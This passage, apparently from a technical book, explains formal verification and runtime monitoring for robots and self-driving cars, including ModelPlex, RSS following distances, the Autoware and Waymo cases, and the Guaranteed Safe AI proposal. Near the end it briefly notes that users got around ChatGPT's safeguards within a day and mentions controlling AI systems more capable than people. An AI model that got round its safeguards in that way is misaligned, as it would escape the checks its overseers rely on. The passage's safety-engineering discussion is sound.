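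These figures provide little evidence about the guard. The instruction was to swing by 0.8 radians and the largest error was 0.034, so the joint never went beyond about 0.83, and the barrier at 0.9 probably had nothing to correct. A more useful test would give the robot instructions that lead it into the barrier, run it with and without the guard, and count the violations and the tasks it fails to finish.

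It is also much harder to define h for a robot in a kitchen or a hospital. A joint angle comes from a reliable sensor, but the distance to a person may come from a neural network that has to recognise the person in an image. If the network fails to detect somebody, the barrier function uses the wrong distance and lets a dangerous command through. A laser scanner avoids this problem by measuring the distance to whatever is there, but then the robot has to treat a curtain like a wall. An instruction such as "don't put anything hot near the patient" also requires somebody to define "hot" and "near" as quantities that the robot can measure.

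## A driving program checked against its verified model

Runtime guards and proofs both depend on the plant model. Nobody can prove in advance that a machine will always fit its model, because that would require an exact description of the machine. But a program can check the fit step by step while the machine runs. The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into such a program.

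### One line of code and two checks

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a flow f into the tank, which is negative if water leaves, and at most ε seconds pass before it chooses again. With x for the water level and m for the maximum, the model fits on one line:

```
( f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); t := 0; { x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε } )*
```

The command f := * sets the flow f to an arbitrary number, and the test after it discards flows that could overfill the tank before the next decision. In this model the level provably stays between 0 and m.

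The real controller may follow any filling strategy. The monitor takes readings at the start and end of each cycle and makes two checks, where x⁺ is the later level:

- **Controller check:** −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- **Plant check:** x⁺ = x + ft, with x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres and now contains 99, and the controller sets the inflow every 2 seconds. The controller check accepts any inflow up to 0.5 litres per second. If the controller sets it to 0.5, the level should be 99.75 litres after 1.5 seconds. A reading of 99.9 fails the plant check, perhaps because a valve has stuck. A reading of 99.5 also fails, although a leak would not make the tank overflow. The plant check tests whether the reading fits the model, not whether the tank is safe. Real readings never match the model exactly, so a practical monitor has to tolerate small differences.

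Monitoring the safety rule itself, x ≤ m, would be simpler, but it would detect a problem only once the tank had overflowed. Monitoring the invariant would be just as late, because for this tank the invariant is the same condition.

Writing the checks by hand invites mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of someone who sees t := 0 in the program and requires t = 0 in the check, forgetting that the clock runs afterwards. ModelPlex derives the checks by proof instead. It starts from the formula

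⟨one round of the loop⟩ (x = x⁺)

which means that some run of one round leads from the earlier readings to the later ones. This formula is too slow to evaluate during operation, since it contains choices and a differential equation. The prover therefore works out beforehand a formula of plain arithmetic that implies it, and the monitor only has to insert the readings.

### What a failed check can trigger

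The controller check runs before a command reaches the valve, so if the check fails, the monitor can discard the command and use one from the fallback controller instead.

A plant check fails only after the physical system has departed from its model. Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* notes that there is "no source code for physics", so a monitor can only observe the motion and start the best available fallback. It can command the inlet valve to close, but it can't undo the inflow that has already occurred, and a stuck valve may not close.

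ModelPlex therefore adds a prediction check when the controller makes its decision, which assumes that the real plant may deviate from the model by up to a stated amount. For example, if the true inflow can exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, the tank with 99 litres may take only 0.4 litres per second instead of 0.5. If a later plant check fails, the tank is still safe at that moment, provided the deviation stayed within the limit. No guarantee is possible without such a limit. Frequent failures of the plant check suggest that the model needs revision.

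The Simplex architecture also switches to a fallback, but Platzer points out that ModelPlex's monitors come with a correctness proof and check the physics as well as the commands. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors don't show the full state.

A monitor also has to run on a real processor, which rounds numbers. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the tool VeriPhy to compile a ModelPlex monitor and its fallback into machine code, with a chain of proofs that the code keeps to the verified model. The proofs span several programs. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, KeYmaera X proves the model safe, and the prover Isabelle/HOL handles the interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds instead of exact numbers.

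The robot has to follow waypoints, points along a planned path, within a fixed tolerance and at set speeds. The proof assumes perfect sensing and does not cover avoiding obstacles, which is left to the planner that chooses the waypoints. In a driving simulator, controllers that drove more aggressively broke the model's assumptions more often.

### Autoware's trajectory follower

Daisuke Ishii adapted this robot model to a full driving program in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026). Autoware is open-source software for self-driving vehicles, used in research and on real roads. Its perception software detects what is around the car, its planning software produces a path of waypoints, and its trajectory follower turns the path into steering and acceleration commands. Ishii studied only the trajectory follower.

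The usual model for such a car is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another:

```
X′ = v cos ψ,  Y′ = v sin ψ,  ψ′ = (v/L) tan δ,  v′ = a
```

Here (X, Y) is the position of the rear axle, ψ the car's heading, v its speed and L the distance between the axles. The controller sets the steering angle δ and the acceleration a. A car with L = 2.8 metres and its wheels turned by 10 degrees drives in a circle with a radius of about 16 metres.

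The sine, cosine and tangent make proofs difficult, so Ishii describes the motion as seen from the driver's seat. The car stays at the origin and a single waypoint at (x, y) moves towards it, with x measured forwards and y to the left:

```
x′ = v(ky − 1),  y′ = −vkx,  v′ = a
```

The model replaces the steering angle with the curvature k, which is one divided by the radius of the car's path, and this removes the trigonometric functions. The model also leaves out Autoware's control law. In each round the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that pass certain tests, so the proofs cover Autoware's method and many others.

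Autoware normally steers along the arc that leads through the waypoint. For a waypoint x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the arc has curvature k = 2y/(x² + y²), so a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left gives a radius of 26 metres. But Autoware keeps switching to later waypoints before it reaches the current one, and each switch changes the curvature. The tests limit how far these changes may pull the car away from the original waypoint.

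### Two proofs and three conditions

Ishii proved two properties of this model in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that the waypoint always stays within a band of tolerance ε around the car's arc, and that whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range. The liveness property is that from any state the model can reach, if the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, at least one sequence of commands brings the car to within ε of the waypoint at a permitted speed. Bohrer and colleagues had proved similar properties, but their proofs relied on features that KeYmaera X no longer has, so Ishii had to write new ones.

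The proofs apply to Autoware only while three conditions hold, and the monitor checks these:

- **Init** applies at the start. The car must not be rolling backwards, its arc must pass close enough to the waypoint, and it must have enough room to reach the target speed.
- **Feas** applies at every step and concerns steering. Its main part is |k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε. With the waypoint above and ε = 0.2 metres, the radius may be anything between about 23.6 and 28.9 metres.
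- **Go** also applies at every step and concerns acceleration. The command must be within the car's limits and leave enough distance to reach the target speed.

For a car going too fast, Go is essentially the train's constraint on the braking point. Suppose a car on a straight road drives at 10 m/s and should pass the waypoint at 5 m/s, with a tolerance of 0.8 m/s. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s² and gets a new command every 0.03 seconds, it can hold its speed until the waypoint is about 22.6 metres away.

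Ishii also proves that if these conditions hold, the simpler model can reproduce every move of the bicycle model. The simpler model's safety property then also holds for the bicycle model.

Ishii describes the monitor as a manual version of ModelPlex, so it lacks the proof that ModelPlex supplies with each monitor. It also has no direct counterpart to the plant check. Its conditions use the car's measured position and speed, but none compares the car's new position with the one the equations predict.

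### What the simulations showed

Ishii generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. In each one, the car starts from rest, drives to a goal and stops. Every task ran on two simulators, a simple one and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. AWSIM is the more demanding test because the simple simulator moves the car by the same equations as the bicycle model.

The monitor examined the recorded runs in overlapping windows. A new window began every 50 steps and lasted until the car reached the waypoint that it was heading for at the start. Depending on the tolerances, this gave 2,651 to 2,817 windows for the simple simulator and 1,972 to 2,054 for AWSIM. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

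| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Init failed at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Every condition met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Every condition met, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| Feas or Go violated, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Feas or Go violated, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The verified model therefore accounts for about five sixths of the windows in one simulator and three quarters in the other. The proofs give no guarantee for the rest. Some violations came from the acceleration command. Ishii had set Autoware to stay within 1 m/s² and allowed 1.5 m/s² in the model, but the logs contained values of up to 2.5 m/s².

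Tightening the position tolerance to 0.05 metres reduces the share of windows that meet every condition and reach the waypoint to 63.9 per cent in the simple simulator and 43.7 per cent in AWSIM. Loosening it to 0.8 metres raises the share only slightly, to 84.9 and 80.7 per cent. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

At every tested tolerance, the car reached its waypoint in every window that met all the conditions. Ishii takes this as confirmation that the monitor's verdicts are sound. The evidence comes from these runs and does not follow from the liveness proof, which shows only that some sequence of commands would reach the waypoint. Autoware might choose a different sequence. For example, a car that stops 10 metres short of a waypoint whose target speed is 5 m/s, and never moves again, can satisfy all three conditions forever.

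The zero count is also weak evidence that Autoware always arrives, though it is a useful test of the monitoring program. Ishii left out windows whose recordings ended before the car reached the waypoint, so a car that stopped for good might not have counted as a miss. A car that drives past the waypoint can hardly miss it without violating a condition, because the conditions tighten as the car approaches. On a straight path, Feas requires the waypoint to be less than ε to the side.

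### What the study leaves open

The proof covers path tracking, so if Autoware's planner draws a path through a parked van, a car that follows the path accurately and hits the van still meets every condition. Ishii lists collision avoidance as future work.

The monitor also ran only after the simulations had ended, so it could not intervene. Ishii considers it fast enough to run during a drive but leaves enforcement to later work. Enforcement would require a fallback, which the study doesn't propose.

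Some tasks failed altogether. Seven in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because of planning or control failures, and other AWSIM runs broke off before the goal. The error messages mention sensor data and planned paths, but Ishii could not determine the cause. Runs tended to fail on bends with a radius under 5 metres. Because the analysis leaves out failed tasks, the percentages may make Autoware look better than it is on tight bends. (An earlier version of the paper counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failed. Ishii now attributes these presumably to a fault in running the batch, and has repeated them.)

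### A car that stuttered in an intersection

Tight turns also caused trouble for Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition. In a qualifying test with left turns into traffic, Alice got stuck at a sharp corner, repeatedly starting and stopping in the middle of an intersection, and nearly caused a collision. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, trace this to three parts of the software that each did their job:

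1. The planner asked for a sharp left turn.
2. The controller limited the steering at low speed to protect the steering mechanism, so Alice drifted off the path.
3. The obstacle avoidance system braked because Alice was too far from the path, which reduced the speed and therefore the available steering.

Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test driving had not revealed the problem. The effect can be strong. Suppose the controller allows 0.1 radians of steering for each metre per second of speed and the axles are 3.5 metres apart, two of the values the researchers consider. The tightest possible turn then has a radius of 6.4 metres at 5 m/s but 35 metres at 1 m/s.

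To analyze such systems, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues defined periodically controlled hybrid automata, in which the controller sets its commands at roughly regular intervals. A new path or a braking signal may arrive at any time, but it affects the commands only at the next control step.

The regular timing makes invariants easier to prove. For example, suppose a controller acts every 0.1 seconds, making a quantity s fall at a rate of 1 if it is above 1 and rise at a rate of 1 otherwise. The claim is that s stays between 0.9 and 1.1. If s is at or below 1 when the controller acts, it rises by only 0.1 before the next control step, so it can't pass the upper limit. If s is above 1, it moves away from the upper limit. The lower limit works the same way. In general, the proof must show that the controller either acts again before the state can reach the boundary or has chosen a command that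 moves the state inwards there, and neither check requires solving a differential equation.

With this method, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues proved that Alice stays within a fixed distance of its path and keeps reaching waypoints if the planner and the brakes meet certain conditions. The path before a sharp turn must be long enough for Alice to correct earlier errors. Braking must not begin at too low a speed or last too long. Parameters that permit sharper turns allow braking only at higher speeds. The team had not worked out this trade-off before the competition, and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed.

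Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that the design was sound and the choice of parameters was at fault. In simulation, Alice completed a sharp left turn when the path met their condition but stuttered, as it had in the competition, when the path violated the condition. Software could test the condition whenever the planner proposes a new path, before the car enters the intersection.

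## Cars on public roads: rules that depend on other people

The proofs for Alice and for Ishii's model of Autoware cover how closely a car follows its planned path, but whether the car hits anybody also depends on other drivers. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can't stop one of them from swerving into it. It could avoid being surrounded only by staying in the car park, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) remark in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

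The three worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems. They gave up on a guarantee against all accidents and drew instead on the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver prepares for the worst that others may reasonably do, which excludes many things they could physically do.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses this idea mathematically by formalising five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. Mobileye's researchers propose it as an alternative to demonstrating safety through test miles, which would take too long and have to be repeated after every software change.

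### The following distance

The first rule requires a safe distance between two cars in the same lane. The front car drives at speed v₂ and may brake at up to b₂. The rear car drives at speed v₁, takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b₁ or harder.

In the worst case the rear car covers v₁ρ + aρ²/2 before it brakes and (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) while braking. The front car covers v₂²/(2b₂) before it stops. The gap must therefore be larger than

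d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or larger than zero, if the formula gives a negative number. This is the ground robot's braking test minus the front car's own stopping distance. (The curve in the adaptive cruise control enforcer was a simpler relative, with equal brakes and no delay.)

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s².

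| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car before braking | 10.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s | 55.13 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | −25.00 m |
| Required gap | 40.38 m |

The 25 metres in the third row apply only if the front car needs some distance to stop. If the front car hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly, the rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop. With a gap of 40.4 metres, the rear car would hit the front car at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

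The rear car might still avoid a collision, depending on what b₁ means. Hasuo's introduction to the method, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), defines b₁ as the hardest *comfortable* braking. A rear car that can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency would stop within 37.8 metres, but one whose brakes can deliver only 4 m/s² has no such reserve.

Mobileye's researchers reject the larger gap because it would mean treating every car ahead as stationary. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres behind the next one, and they point out that motorway drivers commonly keep a much shorter distance.

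### From two cars to all traffic

The formula compares only the points where the two cars come to rest, so the proof also has to rule out contact before then. The proof assumes that b₂ is larger than b₁. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, then once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. So the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula rules out contact at the end.

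Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is too small, and the rear car must then follow a "proper response". For ρ seconds it may do anything within its acceleration limit. After that it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It may not set off while the gap is too small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this is enough to prevent collisions. They divide the drive into stretches that each begin in a safe situation. No collision can happen while the situation stays safe. When it becomes dangerous, the response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again, and the next stretch begins. The proof therefore covers a drive of any length, much as an invariant would.

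On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. RSS defines a safe sideways distance in the same way as the lengthways one, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A driver who drifts towards a neighbour must stop drifting if it was the sideways distance, and a driver who closes in from behind must brake if it was the lengthways distance.

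Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), each car works out its duties towards every other car separately and follows the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only because the duties can't contradict each other. In Masson's example of a car between two others, RSS avoids the conflict by making the driver behind responsible for the rear gap.

The resulting theorem, which the researchers call "utopia", is that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, adapts RSS to automatic braking in cars with human drivers, and its guarantee also holds only when everyone complies.

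The claim about a single car on a road with ordinary drivers is narrower. A car that follows the rules will not run into the car ahead, provided the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b₂. The researchers also say that such a car is never responsible for an accident, but this follows largely from their definition, in which a road user is responsible if it failed to respond properly. A court may define responsibility differently. Hasuo rigorously proves the claim about hitting the car ahead but argues only informally for the claim about responsibility, because the five common-sense rules are not mathematical statements.

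Hidden objects complicate blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary lorry. The following car can't stop in time and has no room to swerve, so it hits the lorry. It complied with RSS, which let it assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but didn't hit anything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that this accident has no clear culprit.

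Pedestrians are covered by similar rules with different numbers. On a residential street they have priority, and anyone standing there has a protected circle around them. Its radius is 50 centimetres, assuming a delay of half a second and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and stopping. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out anyway, the car must brake, but it isn't responsible for hitting her if she was already within its stopping distance. The ground robot's passive safety rule had no such exception, because it assumed only that people have a top speed.

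### Ice, hills and unknown brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how well the following distance works in real-world conditions. Intel supported the research and employed Weast, so the criticism came from inside the project.

Koopman and colleagues first found a case in which the formula gives too small a gap, and they added a term to cover it. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², and ignore the delay. The stopping distances are 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front one before their speeds become equal after 2.5 seconds. With a gap of 6.25 metres, they collide while both are still moving, even though their calculated stopping positions do not overlap. The original proof excludes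 this case by assuming that the rear car has the weaker brakes.

Their larger objection concerns the braking rates, which depend on the tyres, the road surface and the slope. Bends matter too, because the grip that a tyre uses for turning isn't available for braking. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, different roads give very different distances:

| Conditions | Rear braking | Front braking | Required gap |
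|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and dry | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 10 per cent downhill | 3 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 55.2 m |
| Slippery for both cars | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 70.5 m |
| Slippery for the rear car only | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 95.5 m |

The last row is a realistic case. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. An average grip figure for the road, such as one from a weather service, wouldn't show the difference.

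The rear car also can't determine how well the front car can brake. Most vehicles aren't designed to brake at more than 1 g (about 10 m/s²), but an owner can fit better brakes or stickier tyres. The rear car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on the assumptions about both cars' brakes. A car that always kept the worst-case gap would be unusable in traffic, even in good weather.

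Mobileye's paper had already discussed part of this. It proposes that regulators set the parameters, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and states that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the chosen limit. A higher limit covers more cars but requires larger gaps between them.

Koopman and colleagues go further and divide the operational design domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, flat, divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover icy hills. Within each, the parameters have firm limits and the safe distance can be proved. The uncertainty is then about whether the car has picked the right micro-ODD, and the car may use probabilities and context to choose. If a ball rolls into the street, a child is likely to follow, so the car should switch to a micro-ODD that permits only very low speeds. It should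 also slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without waiting to detect ice.

This division of labour is sensible, but the proof holds only if the right domain was chosen. Conditions can also change after braking has begun, as when a car on a steep descent meets ice halfway down. The domain has to allow for such changes in advance, or the proved distance will be too short. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between domains to future work.

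### A standard for assumptions, and a logic for goals

Every safety model, including RSS, needs assumptions about other road users. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption a model should make in common situations, such as how hard other road users may brake and how long they take to respond. Manufacturers still have to choose the values and defend their choices, so the standard makes the assumptions easier to inspect but doesn't establish whether they are right.

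Hasuo reduces RSS to pairs, each with a condition that a car can check now and a response that is safe from any state where the condition holds. These pairs fit the Simplex architecture, where the monitor checks the condition and the response is the fallback. Covering every situation is difficult because each kind needs its own pair and its own proof, and there are a great many kinds. Hasuo answers that a guard with an incomplete list still protects the car in the situations on the list, and that a proved rule never has to be proved again.

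In 2022 he also noted that the existing proofs were done by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reported a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X that cars following RSS don't collide lengthways. The same project compiled the model into Python code for simulations, and the proof carries over to that code.

A car that avoids collisions may still not reach its destination, as the ground robot's proofs showed. Hasuo and his co-authors therefore developed dFHL, a program logic for proving that a response is safe and also reaches a goal. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its basic statement, {A} α {B} : S. This means that if condition A holds at the start, manoeuvre α ends with goal B achieved, and safety condition S holds throughout. Two such statements can be joined if the goal of the first is the starting condition of the second.

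A standard example is a car that has to cross two lanes and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains how to derive the car's rules by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and needs three seconds for each lane change (these numbers are invented).

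1. To stop at the point, the car must be on the shoulder at least 12.5 metres before it.
2. The change onto the shoulder takes 30 metres, so it must begin at least 42.5 metres before the point.
3. The first lane change must begin at least 72.5 metres before the point.

Each step also needs safe gaps to the cars in the next lane. A car that followed only the original rules might brake for one neighbouring car after another and pass the stopping point without changing lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds rules of this kind to the Simplex architecture so the fallback can bring the car to a proper stopping place.

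### Traffic law as formulas

RSS interprets the duty of care, while other researchers translate the traffic code itself into temporal logic. Under Germany's road traffic regulations, for example, a driver must generally leave a large enough gap to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and the driver ahead must not brake sharply without a compelling reason.

A first attempt at the duty of the driver behind is

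□ (f is ahead of r in the same lane → gap ≥ d)

with the box for "always" and d from the formula above. This is too strict, since a driver who cuts in would put the one behind in breach of the law at once. A better version gives the driver behind some time, say three seconds:

□ (f is ahead of r in the same lane, and has not cut in within the last 3 seconds → gap ≥ d)

Suppose a car cuts in 30 metres ahead of another, and both are driving at 20 m/s. The required gap is 40.4 metres. If the driver behind brakes gently at 1 m/s², after two seconds the gap has grown to 32 metres and the required gap has fallen to 29.4 metres, because the car behind is slower. Three seconds is enough time to restore the required gap here, but that figure isn't in the regulations, so somebody has to choose it.

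The other vague terms need similar decisions. "Suddenly" becomes the front car's braking limit b₂. "As a rule" implies exceptions, for example in slow queues, which the formula has to list. "Sharply" needs a threshold. "Without a compelling reason" is the hardest. The formula is short enough:

□ (f brakes at more than the threshold → f has a compelling reason)

A computer can't evaluate the rule until somebody defines "compelling reason". A child on the road is one. A pigeon probably isn't, and a dog might be, depending on its size and on who is following. The programmer has to decide such cases before the car is sold and can't leave them to the courts, as a lawyer can. The car then has to identify what is on the road, for example by distinguishing a dog from a paper bag.

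Temporal logic can express whether a rule was kept or broken, but it has no separate way to express permission. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) therefore restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this logic, a car can be obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The study omits the equations of motion so that its conclusions hold for any vehicle, which means a separate proof is needed to show that a particular car can physically meet its obligations.

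### Checking each plan against every lawful move

RSS needs a rule for each kind of situation. Online verification instead checks the actual situation while the car is driving. Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff favour this approach because no two traffic situations are the same, and even after grouping similar ones there would be too many to verify in advance.

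The software calculates a reachable set for every other road user. Suppose another car drives at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 3 m/s² and can brake at 8 m/s². After two seconds, it will be between 6 and 26 metres further along its lane, and after four seconds, between 6 and 64 metres. If the software also assumes that the driver keeps to a speed limit of 50 km/h, the four-second maximum falls to 53 metres.

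Without traffic law, the sets would soon grow to cover the whole road and leave no room to drive. The software keeps them small enough to be useful by assuming that other cars obey the law, so it leaves out cars that run red lights or cross solid lines. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that both this method and RSS exclude behaviour for which somebody else would be solely to blame.

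Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published a full version in 2020. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a release from their university, TUM in Munich, the software looks three to six seconds ahead. The car may follow a planned route only if the route stays clear of all the reachable sets and the software has found an emergency manoeuvre that gets the car out of danger without endangering others. If the next plan fails the check, the car can fall back on the last emergency manoeuvre, which remains safe as long as everyone else has stayed within the reachable sets.

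The calculation has to be fast, so it over-approximates by using simplified models in which cars and pedestrians can move more freely than real ones.

The team tested the software in simulations built from recordings of test drives in Munich. Althoff reports that the software prevented accidents, always brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make the car drive worse. The last result is the most interesting because worst-case methods tend to be too cautious. But the release doesn't include the number of situations or emergency stops, and testing the method's assumption that others obey the law would require drivers who don't.

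At a 2024 seminar that Koopman co-organised, participants from industry and universities noted successful experiments in verifying decision-making and path planning (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, 2024). But they thought it unlikely that anyone could model neural networks formally, and they still considered specifying what a network must recognise in an image an open problem.

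### Three incidents

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars. In its recall report to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it wrote that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when the car should have stayed where it was.

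The first impact broke an assumption, since no following or crossing rule allows for a person who lands in the lane inside the stopping distance. Under RSS, the human driver would be responsible. The car then dragged the person because its perception software misclassified the crash as a side impact and didn't recognise that somebody was underneath, and its rule for what to do next relied on that error. The plant model wasn't at fault, since the brakes and steering did what the software commanded.

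RSS wouldn't have helped, because it regulates the distance to people around the car. A different formal rule might have helped, one that keeps the car still after any contact until a person has confirmed that nobody is under it. The rule would have to cover every kind of contact, because one that applied only after "a collision with a pedestrian" would have depended on the same faulty perception. The mine tunnel had a similar precaution, a ban on restarting before every machine had reported a stop. On a public road, the contact rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless scrape.

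American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software of about 3,000 vehicles because the cars could drive past such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded repeated violations, and reported more after a software update meant to prevent them.

Here the car's behaviour broke a traffic rule without necessarily breaking a safe distance. A robotaxi can pass a stationary bus with plenty of room on every side, so RSS's distance formulas may find nothing wrong. The law is stricter because a child may step out from in front of the bus. It is also unusually easy to formalise:

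□ (a bus ahead has stopped with its red lights flashing → the car does not pass it)

A runtime monitor with this rule could have caught the violations in which the car had detected the signals, but not any in which the cameras had missed them.

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during school drop-off. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked car, and her injuries were minor. Waymo said that its robotaxi had braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough for a street with a school and young pedestrians.

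By Waymo's account, the car detected the child as soon as she appeared and braked hard, so neither perception nor the brakes failed. The open question is what the car should have assumed about the space behind the parked vehicle. RSS as published lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly enter its path, and this car complied with RSS under that assumption. Koopman and colleagues' scheme would instead classify a school street at drop-off time as a domain where children are likely to run into the road.

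A slightly lower speed might have been enough. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it travelled about 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour and needed less than half a metre more to stop. With the same braking, a car that began at the same spot at just under 16 miles per hour would have stopped in time. A formal rule could have enforced such a speed limit, but only if somebody had first decided how close to the car a hidden child might appear.

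## Can a guarantee survive in an open environment?

Every safety proof for a car on a public road needs an assumption about what other people will do, and nobody can make them behave as assumed. Some researchers still want strong guarantees for machines that work anywhere, including AI systems much more general than a car, while others think the world is too complicated for such guarantees.

### A proposal for guarantees everywhere

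*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

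In the terms used for the cart, the world model combines the plant with the environment, the specification is the safety rule, and KeYmaera X is a verifier. The new part is the scope, which ranges from household robots and medical diagnosis to the long-term aim of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing too weak for this. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

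"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proved faithful to the laws of physics is at level 4. Engineers can write a world model by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable. To model people, ecosystems or the economy, they would probably need machine learning.

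The model can give a set of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which one will occur, and the verifier then checks all of them. The ground robot's proofs already treat people this way.

For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full set of rules for the modelled scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules for everything else. Runtime monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. The backup has its own model, which still depends on assumptions, though weaker ones.

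They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the probability that the proof holds is at least about 96.5 per cent for a one-hour drive and 70 per cent for ten hours. If ε is one in a billion, the probability for one hour rises to 99.996 per cent. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, which must include the probability of events that nobody has thought of.

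The second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This may be true of a machine that outwits people, but it doesn't help with one that does harm through ignorance, like a car that fails to recognise ice.

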